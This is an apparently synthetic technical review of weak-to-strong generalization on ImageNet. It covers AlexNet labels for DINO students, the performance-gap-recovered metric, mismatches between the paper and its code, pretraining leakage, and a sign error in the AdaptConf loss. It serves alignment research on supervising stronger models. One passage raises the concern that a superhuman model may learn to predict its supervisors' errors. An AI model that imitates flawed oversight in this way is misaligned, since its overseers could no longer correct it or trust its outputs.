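# Weak-to-strong generalization on ImageNet: small convolutional supervisors and self-supervised vision students

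## The setup and its terms

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than that model. Most research on it concerns language models, but a smaller line of work uses photographs. In that work, the teacher, or weak supervisor, is typically AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong student is a much better network such as DINO, which first learned to represent images without labels. The experiments measure how much more accurate the student is than its teacher, and how far it falls short of the accuracy it would reach with correct labels.

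The question comes from AI safety. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, starts with how developers steer current models. People judge a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only while people can judge the outputs. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. To study a version of this problem immediately, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman model.

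It isn't obvious that the student should do better than its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. A student that reproduced them perfectly would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. Burns and colleagues hope that pretraining will help the student do better. If the student already has features that separate beagles from foxhounds, the weak labels only need to indicate which distinction matters, and they can do that while being wrong fairly often. Whether this works depends largely on the kind of error. If the teacher mislabels one beagle in four more or less at random, most beagles still get the correct label, but if it mislabels every beagle standing on grass, the student can learn that rule as easily as the right one.

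### Three training runs and one ratio

Each experiment needs three training runs. First, researchers train the weak supervisor on ground truth, meaning the dataset's own labels, and use it to label images outside its training set. Second, they train the strong student on those weak labels. Third, they train the same strong model on ground truth instead, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling. The third run serves only for measurement, because the correct labels would be missing in the situation the experiment imitates.

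Burns and colleagues combine the three accuracies into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 50 percent of the test images right, the student 65 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student closes 15 of them, so PGR is 50 percent. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0 percent, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100 percent. Values outside that range are possible.

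Accuracies of 78, 79 and 80 percent also give a PGR of 50 percent, although this student gained one point and the other gained 15. A small gap also makes the ratio unstable. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy near 80 percent has a standard error of about 0.18 points from the choice of images alone. If the student's score shifts by that much, PGR moves by 0.6 percentage points when the gap is 30 points, and by 9 when the gap is 2 points. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

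### The images and the networks

In this literature, ImageNet nearly always means the 1,000-class dataset used in a yearly recognition contest. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers withhold the labels of another 100,000 test images, so researchers typically report accuracy on the validation set (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). Some classes are narrow, including 120 dog breeds. Each image has one label, which paid online workers confirmed by vote. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the labelled one.

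AlexNet won that contest in 2012. It is a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and it classifies somewhat under 60 percent of the validation images correctly. ResNet, a later convolutional network, adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer, which makes much deeper networks trainable. The common version, ResNet-50, has 50 layers but about 23 million parameters, compared with some 60 million for AlexNet. In these experiments, "weak" refers to a model's accuracy and has little to do with its size.

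The vision transformer (ViT) uses self-attention instead of convolution as its main operation. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, which update every vector with a weighted mixture of the others. One extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the whole image. ViT-B/8 is the "base" size, with 85 million parameters, and uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 patches.

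### Learning from images without labels

A network pretrained on ground truth would already contain the answers that the weak supervisor is supposed to teach. The strong students in vision therefore mostly come from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images and no class labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which works with either a ResNet or a ViT. DINO has an internal "teacher" and "student" of its own. These are two copies of one architecture, and they have nothing to do with the weak supervisor and the strong student. Training goes as follows:

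1. From each image, the program cuts two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also distorts them, for instance by changing their colours.
2. The internal student processes all the crops, the internal teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a list of scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. The positions in the list have no names, and no one has decided that any of them stands for "beagle".
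3. The program adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities for one crop move towards the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same image. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy −Σ p(teacher) log p(student), added up over the pairs of crops. A small crop may show only an ear, so the student does well on this task if its features link the ear to the rest of the dog.
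4. The teacher receives no such adjustment. After every step its weights become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's weights, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training. The teacher is thus a slow-moving average of past students.
5. Two operations prevent collapse, in which both networks agree trivially by giving the same output for every image. Centering subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no single position dominates. On its own it would push the outputs towards a uniform distribution, and sharpening, which makes the teacher's probabilities more peaked, counteracts that.

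The teacher has to lag behind the student. Of the teachers Caron and colleagues tried, the moving average gave the best accuracy, 72.8 percent. When they used a plain copy of the current student instead, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A teacher that kept the student's weights from the previous epoch (one full pass through the training images) still reached 66.6 percent.

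DINO was pretrained on ImageNet's own images with the labels removed, yet its features line up surprisingly well with the classes. Caron and colleagues classified each validation image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, and a small ViT reached 78.3 percent accuracy this way. Because labels were used only in the vote, images of the same class must already lie near each other in the feature space, and under that condition an error-prone teacher might be good enough. DINO also lessens a problem that Burns and colleagues see in their own language experiments and call pretraining leakage. Text written by people contains human-level answers, so a language model may have been trained on the solution to a task before the weak supervisor labels anything.

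Two other students appear in later experiments. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) kept DINO's objective and added a second one. The internal student receives an image with some patches masked and is trained to match the internal teacher's output for those patches. They trained on 142 million images, which they assembled by searching a large pool of web images for ones similar to those in curated collections, including ImageNet.

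*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75 percent of an image's patches and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. It needs no internal teacher. After pretraining, users discard the decoder, which reconstructs the pixels, and keep the encoder.

### Probes, fine-tuning and kinds of label

A pretrained network still has to learn the 1,000 class names, and there are two standard ways to teach it. A linear probe freezes the network and trains a single linear classifier on its features. Fine-tuning also updates the network's own weights. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. With true labels, He and colleagues got 73.5 percent from a large MAE model with a linear probe and 84.9 percent with fine-tuning. Unfreezing only the last of its 24 blocks gave 81.0 percent. MAE's features evidently hold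 a lot of class information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. DINO depends less on the method. Caron and colleagues report 78.2 percent with a probe and 82.8 percent with fine-tuning for ViT-B/16, the version with 16-pixel patches.

The strong ceiling and the PGR therefore depend on how the student is trained. For example, if a hypothetical teacher scores 55 percent and its student scores 65 percent, the PGR is 54 percent against MAE's probe ceiling but 33 percent against its fine-tuning ceiling. The training method probably also affects how much of the teacher's error the student absorbs, because a probe has far fewer adjustable weights with which to fit that error.

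Weak labels can be hard or soft. A hard label names one class, such as "husky". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for malamute and small amounts for the rest. Soft labels show how uncertain the teacher is and which classes it tends to confuse.

### Earlier students that beat their teachers

Training one network on another's outputs is an older technique called knowledge distillation. It is usually used to compress a large teacher network into a small student, but vision researchers had found well before 2023 that students could outperform their teachers.

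Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, had a test error of 17.69 percent. An identical network trained only on the first one's soft labels had an error of 16.69 percent, or 16.93 percent when the true labels were added to the training objective. They also trained this DenseNet on the outputs of four weaker networks, and those runs happen to show how PGR changes as the gap narrows. The table converts their errors to accuracies and uses the DenseNet's own accuracy of 82.31 percent as the ceiling.

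| Weak teacher | Student | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.95% | 75.07% | 5.12 | 41% |
| 74.68% | 81.51% | 6.83 | 90% |
| 79.12% | 82.48% | 3.36 | 105% |
| 80.92% | 83.21% | 2.29 | 165% |

The highest PGR belongs to the student that gained least.

The soft labels in these experiments contained the ground truth, even in runs that left the true labels out of the objective, which limits the resemblance to weak-to-strong generalization. The teachers labelled the same images they had trained on, and Furlanello and colleagues note that such teachers generally reach 100 percent accuracy on the CIFAR training sets. On a text dataset, where the teachers fitted their training data much less closely, students improved only when the objective also included the true labels. Furlanello and colleagues suggest the difference in fit as a possible reason.

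*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) moved to full ImageNet and to a student larger than its teacher. The teacher, which scored 85.0 percent, labelled images from a pool of 300 million unlabelled ones. The student trained on these together with ImageNet's true labels and reached 87.6 percent. After two more rounds, each with the latest student as the new teacher, accuracy reached 88.4 percent. The ceiling model, the larger network trained on ImageNet's labels alone, got 85.5 percent. The PGR formula gives 520 percent for the first round, which mainly indicates that the formula doesn't fit, because the student had millions of images that the ceiling model lacked.

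The "noise" consists of distorted images and randomly disabled parts of the student network. The teacher labels clean images, and the student has to predict the same labels with the noise applied. In a test with a smaller model, a student trained with noise reached 85.1 percent accuracy. Without noise on the teacher-labelled images, it reached 84.3 percent, barely above the teacher's 84.0 percent.

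The oddest of the earlier results is reversed distillation, in which a weak network teaches a stronger one. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 68.38 percent accuracy raised a ResNet-18 from 75.87 to 77.28 percent, and gains across their datasets ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. They also found that a barely trained teacher with 15.48 percent accuracy raised a student from 68.38 to 70.65 percent. That teacher's soft labels can't have carried much information about the classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that they acted like label smoothing, a standard technique that spreads a little probability over the wrong classes to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputes that the two are equivalent, because on four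 text classification tasks they mostly pushed the student's confidence in opposite directions. Either way, the training objective always included the true labels, so the weak teacher only had to add slightly to what they provided, not replace them.

Burns and colleagues distinguish their design from the born-again and Noisy Student work on similar grounds. Those students started from random weights and had access to true labels, whereas a weak-to-strong student starts with pretrained features and gets its labels only from the weak supervisor. The gap between supervisor and student is also wider here. Noisy Student's first teacher was half a point below what the larger network could reach by itself. AlexNet is more than 15 points below DINO's ResNet-50 and more than 20 below its ViT-B/8, which reach 75.3 and 80.1 percent with a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's true labels.

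## The first experiment: AlexNet labels for DINO students, December 2023

Burns and colleagues reported the first weak-to-strong experiment on ImageNet in three paragraphs and a table in an appendix to their paper. Their main experiments use language models from the GPT-4 family, and they added the image experiment partly to address concerns about pretraining leakage. The DINO students trained on AlexNet's labels beat AlexNet by 4 to 8 points and recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet and their own ceilings.

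### From 50,000 photographs to a PGR

Burns and colleagues used an existing AlexNet as the supervisor. It had learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet's training images and true labels, and they used it to label the 50,000 validation images. AlexNet had never trained on those, so it makes the same kinds of error there as on any new photograph. Its top class is wrong for 43.4 percent of them. Its labels for the training images would have been more accurate, and the student would have learned some of the ground truth from them, as happened in the born-again experiments.

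The student is a linear probe on frozen DINO features. The paper gives the main settings, and the code that Burns and colleagues released fills in the rest. The vision part, by Pavel Izmailov, works like this:

1. The program rescales each validation image, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre and runs AlexNet on it. It keeps AlexNet's probabilities for all 1,000 classes, so the weak labels are soft, a detail that the paper leaves out for this experiment.
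2. DINO processes the same square and outputs a list of features, 2,048 numbers for the ResNet-50 and 768 for the ViT-B/8.
3. The program shuffles the images and sets 40,000 aside for training and 10,000 for testing.
4. A linear layer learns to predict AlexNet's probabilities from DINO's features. It minimises the cross-entropy between AlexNet's probabilities and its own, averaged over the images. The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Training lasts 20 epochs for the ResNet-50 and 5 for the ViT-B/8.
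5. A second linear layer starts afresh on the same 40,000 images and for the same number of epochs, but with the true labels. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test images is the strong ceiling.

Only the linear layer is trained, so the student can copy AlexNet's predictions only as far as a linear function of DINO's features can express them. Suppose DINO produces nearly the same features for two beagles, and AlexNet gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The student can barely distinguish them, so it will give both about 0.6, the average, which is enough to classify both correctly. Averaging doesn't help if AlexNet underrates every beagle in the same way.

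Burns and colleagues report these results, with accuracy and PGR in percent:

| Student network | AlexNet | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The ResNet-50 student recovers (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or 57.7 percent, of the accuracy gap between AlexNet and the same network trained on true labels. This matches the published 57.8 up to rounding. For the ViT-B/8, the share is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5 percent. At these accuracies, the ViT-B/8 student would classify about 760 more images correctly out of 10,000 than AlexNet, and 1,070 fewer than the same network trained on true labels.

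The better network gains more points but recovers a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling is much higher. Burns and colleagues summarise both results as a PGR "on the order of 50%", close to what they typically see when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4 on text, and conclude that weak-to-strong generalization isn't confined to language. One supervisor, one dataset and two students are enough to support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence for a trend in student size, especially since the students also differ in architecture and training length.

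### The released code gives different numbers

Burns and colleagues list the accuracies from two ready-made commands, one per student, in the notes that accompany the vision code. AlexNet again scores 56.6 percent. The ResNet-50 student reaches 61.9 percent against a ceiling of 64.5, and the ViT-B/8 student reaches 66.6 percent against a ceiling of 74.0. Burns and colleagues don't calculate the PGRs, but the formula gives 5.3 / 7.9, or 67 percent, for the ResNet-50 and 10.0 / 17.4, or 57 percent, for the ViT-B/8.

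The ViT-B/8 student recovers 41.5 percent of its performance gap in the paper and 57 percent in the released code. Anyone who uses this experiment as a baseline has to choose between the two figures. Later researchers reran the same pair of models.

Some of this could be luck in the choice of test images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.48 points for 64.2 percent on 10,000 images. If two runs each draw their own test images, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.7 points, or slightly less here because both would draw from the same pool of 50,000.

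A different choice of test images could explain three of the four differences. The ResNet-50's ceiling rose by 0.8 points and its student by 1.2, while the ViT-B/8's ceiling fell by 0.9. It is a poor explanation for the fourth, the ViT-B/8 student's rise of 2.4 points, which is about three and a half standard errors. An easier set of images should also have raised the ViT-B/8's ceiling, which fell. If both runs used the code's default shuffle, they had the same test images, and the choice of images explains none of the differences.

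The probe's initial weights and the order of its batches also change from run to run, because the code's random seed fixes only the split into training and test images. Burns and colleagues note that the results may not reproduce exactly because of randomness, and they warn that the codebase as a whole doesn't use exactly the paper's settings. For example, the vision code trains the probe on batches of 100 images, while the paper reports 128. But they publish no spread over repeated runs, and they don't say why the ViT-B/8 student improved by 2.4 points. Until someone does, it is safer to treat that student's PGR as between 40 and 60 percent than to rely on the precise figure of 41.5.

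The ResNet-50's PGR is even less certain because its gap is small. An error of 0.5 percentage points in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 7 points, compared with under 3 for the ViT-B/8. Test sampling alone could produce a difference about as large as the one between the paper's 58 percent and the code's 67 percent.

The code introduces another small mismatch by scoring AlexNet on all 50,000 images but the probes on only 10,000. AlexNet's accuracy on those 10,000 could easily be half a percentage point higher or lower than on the whole set. With the paper's accuracies, a shift of that size would put the ResNet-50's PGR anywhere from 55 to 61 percent, and the ViT-B/8's from 40 to 43 percent. The program already stores AlexNet's predictions for the test images, so scoring it on the same 10,000 would take one more line of code.

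### A ceiling from 40,000 labels

Both ceilings are lower than the accuracies Caron and colleagues got from probes trained on all of ImageNet's true labels. The ResNet-50's ceiling is 11.6 points below their 75.3 percent, and the ViT-B/8's is 5.2 points below their 80.1 percent.

The obvious difference is the amount of data. The ceiling probe is trained on about 40 images per class, compared with nearly 1,300 for a probe on the full training set. Caron and colleagues also measured accuracy with fewer labels, using a smaller ViT with 16-pixel patches. A logistic regression on its frozen features reached 64.5 percent with 1 percent of the training labels and 72.2 percent with 10 percent, while their standard probe on all the labels reached 77.0 percent. The 40,000 images are equivalent to about 3 percent of the training set, so one would expect a shortfall of several points.

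The training recipes differ too. Caron and colleagues trained their probes for 100 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent on randomly cropped and flipped images, and tried several learning rates for each network. They report that probe accuracy varies a lot with the learning rate. Burns and colleagues give a single learning rate for both networks, and the released code uses one fixed crop of each image. Some of the 11.6 and 5.2 points may therefore come from the recipe, but neither paper separates the two effects.

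It also seems natural that the ResNet-50 should lose more accuracy than the ViT-B/8 when labels are scarce. In Caron and colleagues' similarity vote among training images, the ViT-B/8 reached 77.4 percent accuracy, 2.7 points below its probe, while the ResNet-50 reached 67.5 percent, 7.8 points below its probe. Images of the same class evidently lie closer together in the ViT's features, so a few labelled examples should be more useful there.

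The next table shows whether the choice of ceiling affects the PGR. It uses the same AlexNet supervisor and students but replaces each ceiling with the full-data accuracy.

| Student network | Source of student accuracy | PGR with 40,000-image ceiling | PGR with full-data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | Paper | 58% | 22% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Released code | 67% | 28% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | Paper | 42% | 32% |
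| DINO ViT-B/8 | Released code | 57% | 43% |

The ResNet-50's PGR falls by more than half, and the order of the two students reverses. In the paper's numbers, the ResNet-50 looks like the better learner from weak labels only because its own ceiling is just 7.1 points above AlexNet.

The right-hand column is a sensitivity check, not a corrected result. PGR is useful because the student and the ceiling differ only in the quality of their labels. The full-data probe was also trained on 32 times as many images, with a different optimiser and data augmentation. A student trained on 1.28 million AlexNet labels might also do better than one trained on 40,000, but these runs can't show by how much. The published ratio reflects how much accuracy a probe trained on 40,000 images loses because of AlexNet's errors. The other ratio combines that loss with the loss from having few images.

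A real correction would need new runs. Researchers could train AlexNet on half of ImageNet's training set, use it to label the other half, and train both the student and the ceiling model on those 640,000 images. AlexNet would probably become somewhat less accurate, but it would again be labeling images it had not seen in training.

Even at 40,000 images, the ceiling probe lacks information that the student gets from AlexNet's soft labels. These labels carry some of what AlexNet learned from 1.28 million true labels, including hints about which classes look alike, whereas the ceiling probe gets only one class name per image. With 40 images per class, such hints may help a good deal, and they raise the student's accuracy while AlexNet's mistakes lower it. A third probe, trained on AlexNet's hard labels, would help to separate the two effects, but neither the paper nor the notes with the code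 include one.

### Twenty epochs for one student, five for the other

The ResNet-50 probes train for four times as many epochs as the ViT-B/8 probes. Burns and colleagues give no reason, and the difference could matter, because a student that trains longer has more time to learn its teacher's mistakes. They saw this in their language experiments, where accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell within the first epoch when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Stopping at the point with the best accuracy on true labels would have raised PGR on the text classification tasks by about 15 percentage points over its value at the end of training. They call this "cheating" because it relies on the true labels.

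A legitimate alternative is to track how well the student agrees with the weak labels on held-out images or questions, and to stop training when agreement peaks. Burns and colleagues did this when they trained linear probes on text, with a limit of 200 epochs. For images, they report training for a fixed number of epochs, and the released code uses the accuracy after the last epoch, even if an earlier one was better.

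After every epoch, the code records accuracy against the true labels and agreement with AlexNet's top class, both on the 10,000 test images. The learning rate follows a cosine schedule, 0.0005 × (1 + cos(πt/T)) at step t of T, so it falls from 0.001 to zero at the end of training. After 5 epochs of a 20-epoch run, the rate is still at 85 percent of its initial value, so the accuracy at that point isn't what a complete 5-epoch run would give. Comparing training lengths therefore requires running each one in full.

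The experiment also has no third set of images for choosing settings, so anyone who picked the epoch count by true accuracy would be using the same 10,000 images that supply the final score. Burns and colleagues don't explain how they chose 20 and 5 epochs. They do say that, in their work generally, they checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and that they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets as a safeguard. They don't mention holding out any image data for this purpose. If true accuracy guided the epoch counts, the student accuracies are somewhat inflated. Otherwise, the counts are just another difference between the students.

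The agreement figures would have been worth publishing because they would show how many of AlexNet's errors the ViT-B/8 student had picked up. The accuracies alone imply only that the student disagrees with AlexNet on at least about 7.6 percent of the images, and the real figure could be far higher.

### Does the experiment avoid pretraining leakage?

Burns and colleagues write that the image experiment doesn't have the leakage problem, because the DINO models saw no direct supervision for ImageNet or any other classification task. In the 2024 conference version, they go further and say there is "guaranteed to be no pretraining leakage". Whether that is right depends on how broadly one defines leakage.

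If leakage means that the student has already seen answers, the claim holds up well. DINO received only pixels, so it could not be prompted to name a beagle, and the class names enter only through AlexNet's labels. What it learned also goes beyond the list of classes. Caron and colleagues took a small DINO network, which had never been shown object outlines, and compared the regions it attends to with the outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC, a different set of photographs. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap, DINO scored 45.9 and the same architecture trained on ImageNet's class labels scored 27.3.

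But ImageNet's organisers collected candidate photographs class by class and kept only those that the paid workers confirmed. DINO never received the workers' judgements, but they determined which pictures it trained on. Every picture belongs to one of the 1,000 classes on which the student is later tested, and the classes are roughly equal in size. In a random sample of the world's photographs, most of the dog breeds, for instance, would be rare.

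Pictures of this kind also suit DINO, which learns by matching crops of the same image. When a single animal fills the frame, most crops show some part of it. In a photograph of a busy street, one crop might contain a bicycle and another a shop window, so matching them would teach the model much less about either.

An experiment by Caron and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of unlabelled images can matter. They pretrained a small ViT with DINO twice, once on ImageNet and once on about 1.2 million photographs of landmarks, and then used the frozen features to find other pictures of the same building. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is high when the correct matches come first in the list. Landmark pretraining scored 51.5 on the medium-difficulty version of the Oxford test, against 41.8 for ImageNet, and 75.3 on the Paris test, against 63.1. The two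 pretraining sets are about the same size and neither run used labels, so the gain presumably comes from the match between pretraining images and task. Retrieval is a different task from classification, so these figures don't measure how many points ImageNet's curation adds for AlexNet's students, but they make it hard to believe that it adds none.

True labels also had a less direct influence. Caron and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to compare the accuracy of different versions of DINO. When they varied the range of crop sizes, for instance, accuracy in the similarity vote was between 65.6 and 69.8 percent. These comparisons helped them decide which recipe to keep, although no pretraining run used labels. This is normal in the field. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, compares it with other self-supervised methods, all pretrained on ImageNet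 and scored on its validation images.

The word "guaranteed" is therefore justified for class labels but too strong for human supervision more broadly. When Burns and colleagues introduce the leakage problem, they say that their language models' pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans". A million photographs that people sorted by class arguably fit that description too, even without the class names.

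The distinction matters because the experiment imitates a situation that concerns Burns and colleagues, in which a superhuman model might have abilities that no person ever demonstrated to it. People were able to assemble ImageNet because they can recognise the things in it, such as beagles. They couldn't assemble a balanced collection of examples of a concept they can't recognise, so a superhuman model would have to learn it from data that nobody had arranged around it.

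The natural test would be to pretrain DINO on random photographs from the web, train it to classify ImageNet using AlexNet's labels, and measure how much of the gain remains. Caron and colleagues planned to pretrain on random, uncurated images in future work. DINOv2 doesn't answer the question, because its training images were chosen partly for their similarity to ImageNet images.

Burns and colleagues think their setup may be too easy in two ways. One is leakage, and the other is that a superhuman model may be very good at predicting what its human supervisors will say, including their errors, and may simply learn to do that. DINO was not trained to predict AlexNet, and the probe has to reproduce AlexNet's errors using features learned for another purpose. To test the effect of easy copying, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on text in which every prompt already contained the weak supervisor's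 answer. Average PGR dropped from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent.

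## Adaptive confidence distillation, February 2024

The training objective in the AlexNet experiment did nothing to discourage the student from copying AlexNet's mistakes. For their language models, Burns and colleagues had used a confidence loss, which discourages such copying by mixing the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions. Two months later, in *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this loss to image classifiers and proposed a variant, AdaptConf, that sets the mix separately for each image. Among students trained only on a teacher's labels, those trained with AdaptConf had the highest accuracy in every comparison they ran, but the lead over the next-best method was always less than half a percentage point. The printed formula for AdaptConf also does the opposite of what they say it should.

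### The confidence loss and its fixed weight

For one image x, the confidence loss is:

L(x) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's class probabilities and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's soft label. f̂(x) is the student's prediction turned into a hard label, with probability 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. CE is cross-entropy, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. At α = 0 only the first term remains, which is plain distillation.

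The two terms can be written as one cross-entropy with the target (1 − α) f_w + α f̂, where f̂ assigns probability 1 to the student's top class. Suppose the teacher sees a picture of a beagle and gives foxhound a probability of 0.7 and beagle 0.1, while the student gives beagle 0.6 and foxhound 0.2. Plain distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities, and so towards the wrong answer. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.55 for beagle and 0.35 for foxhound, which slightly lowers the student's confidence in beagle but keeps it as the top class.

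The blend protects the student's wrong answers as much as its right ones, so its effect depends on which model is right more often. A student that is more accurate than its teacher must be right more often on the images where they disagree, because the two score the same on all the others. The second term protects more mistakes than correct answers until the student overtakes its teacher, and more correct answers than mistakes after that. At the very start of training, the top class of a new output layer is arbitrary. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α gradually from zero over the first 20 percent of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. On text, the loss helped most when the student was far stronger than its supervisor.

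A student could also reach a degenerate solution, bringing the second term to zero by confidently giving every image the same class. To avoid this in their two-class text tasks, Burns and colleagues set the cut-off between the classes so that half of each batch fell on each side. They consider this practical only when there are few classes, and Guo and colleagues leave it out and take the student's top class.

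Using a single α is crude because it does not account for the student's confidence. In the blended target, the student's class outranks the teacher's whenever the teacher's margin between the two classes is smaller than α/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 that limit is 1, so the student's class ranks first for practically every image, even when the student barely preferred it. At α = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so a moderately confident teacher's class ranks first even when the student is nearly certain of another. The setting these experiments simulate also has no correct labels for choosing α.

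Burns and colleagues had tried a target that adapts to each example. They multiplied the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each class and rescaled the products to sum to 1. In preliminary runs, this target beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than the fixed blend.

### What the printed formula does

AdaptConf keeps the two terms and replaces α with a weight β(x) that the program calculates for each image:

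β(x) = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

Here u is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and its own top class, and v is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities and the teacher's top class, with both classes as hard labels. The expression becomes much simpler once one notices that cross-entropy with a hard label is just −log of the probability given to that class. Let p_s be the student's probability for its own top class and p_w its probability for the teacher's top class. Then e^u = 1/p_s and e^v = 1/p_w, so

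β = (1/p_s) / (1/p_s + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_s).

Since p_s is the student's largest probability, p_w can't exceed it, so β is at most one half. It equals one half when both models predict the same class. When they disagree, β falls as the student's confidence in its own prediction rises. For the beagle, p_s = 0.6 and p_w = 0.2, so β = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the teacher's label gets three quarters of the weight. If the student instead assigned 0.9 to beagle and 0.05 to foxhound, β would drop to about 0.05. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, β would be 0.45.

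Guo and colleagues treat a small difference u between the student's soft and hard labels as a sign of confidence, and they want the weight β to let the student "discern when to prioritize its own predictions". A small u should therefore raise β, but in the printed formula it lowers β. A minus sign inside each exponential would fix this. The weight would then be p_s/(p_s + p_w), which is 0.75 for the beagle and never less than one half.

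The choice of sign decides what the student learns from this picture:

| Objective | Weight on student's own answer | Target for beagle (student now at 0.6) | Target for foxhound (student now at 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| AdaptConf as printed | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.525 |
| AdaptConf with minus signs | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.175 |

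As printed, AdaptConf pushes the student towards foxhound, though less strongly than plain distillation does. With the minus signs, it makes the student more confident in beagle.

The corrected version fits the stated aim but can reinforce the student's own errors. When the two models disagree, p_s + p_w is at most 1, so the weight p_s/(p_s + p_w) is at least p_s. The target for the student's class is then never below its current probability, so training on an image does not push the student away from its own answer to that image. Training on other images can still change the answer because it updates the same parameters, but an error that the student makes across many similar images would tend to reinforce itself. The printed version avoids this problem by favoring the teacher's answer when a confident student disagrees, but it loses most of the protection against the teacher's errors in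 the cases where the student's disagreement is best supported.

The printed version could still be a sensible way to handle noisy labels, though it isn't the method that Guo and colleagues describe. When the models agree, β is one half under either sign, and the target is an even mix of the teacher's soft label and full certainty in the shared class. If the teacher gives that class 0.6, the target gives it 0.8. Two different networks that agree are more likely to be right than either is on a disputed image, so the formula would sharpen the more reliable labels and leave the doubtful ones close to the teacher's.

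Their analysis of β doesn't show which sign they used. They calculated β on CIFAR-100's validation images at four stages of training and found that it equals 0.5 for a growing share of them. They take this as evidence that the student is improving and aligning with the teacher's correct classifications. But under either sign, β is 0.5 whenever the models agree, whether or not they are right, so a student that copied the teacher, mistakes included, would score 0.5 on every image. They also report that β moves towards 0.5 at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities. This too happens under either sign, because the flattening brings p_s and p_w closer together.

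A minus sign lost in typesetting would be the simplest explanation, and the code Guo and colleagues released would settle the question. The code may also differ from the formula in other ways, since the appendix lists a "threshold" for some runs and the printed loss has none. Until the sign is confirmed, the accuracies below are evidence about the method they implemented, but not evidence that it works because it trusts a confident student.

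### Runs that include the true labels

Guo and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment with many of the same networks. In most experiments, the student learned from both the ground truth and the teacher's predictions. A smaller number used only the teacher's predictions, and only these resemble the problem of supervising a model without correct answers.

The next table gives accuracies in percent for the runs with true labels on large datasets. The first two students started from random weights. The other two are ViT-B networks pretrained with MAE on unlabelled ImageNet images. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of these two networks for 100 epochs. iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs labelled by species.

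| Teacher and student | Student trained on true labels alone | Plain distillation | Fixed confidence loss | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (69.75) to ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.47 | 73.68 | 73.80 | 74.16 |
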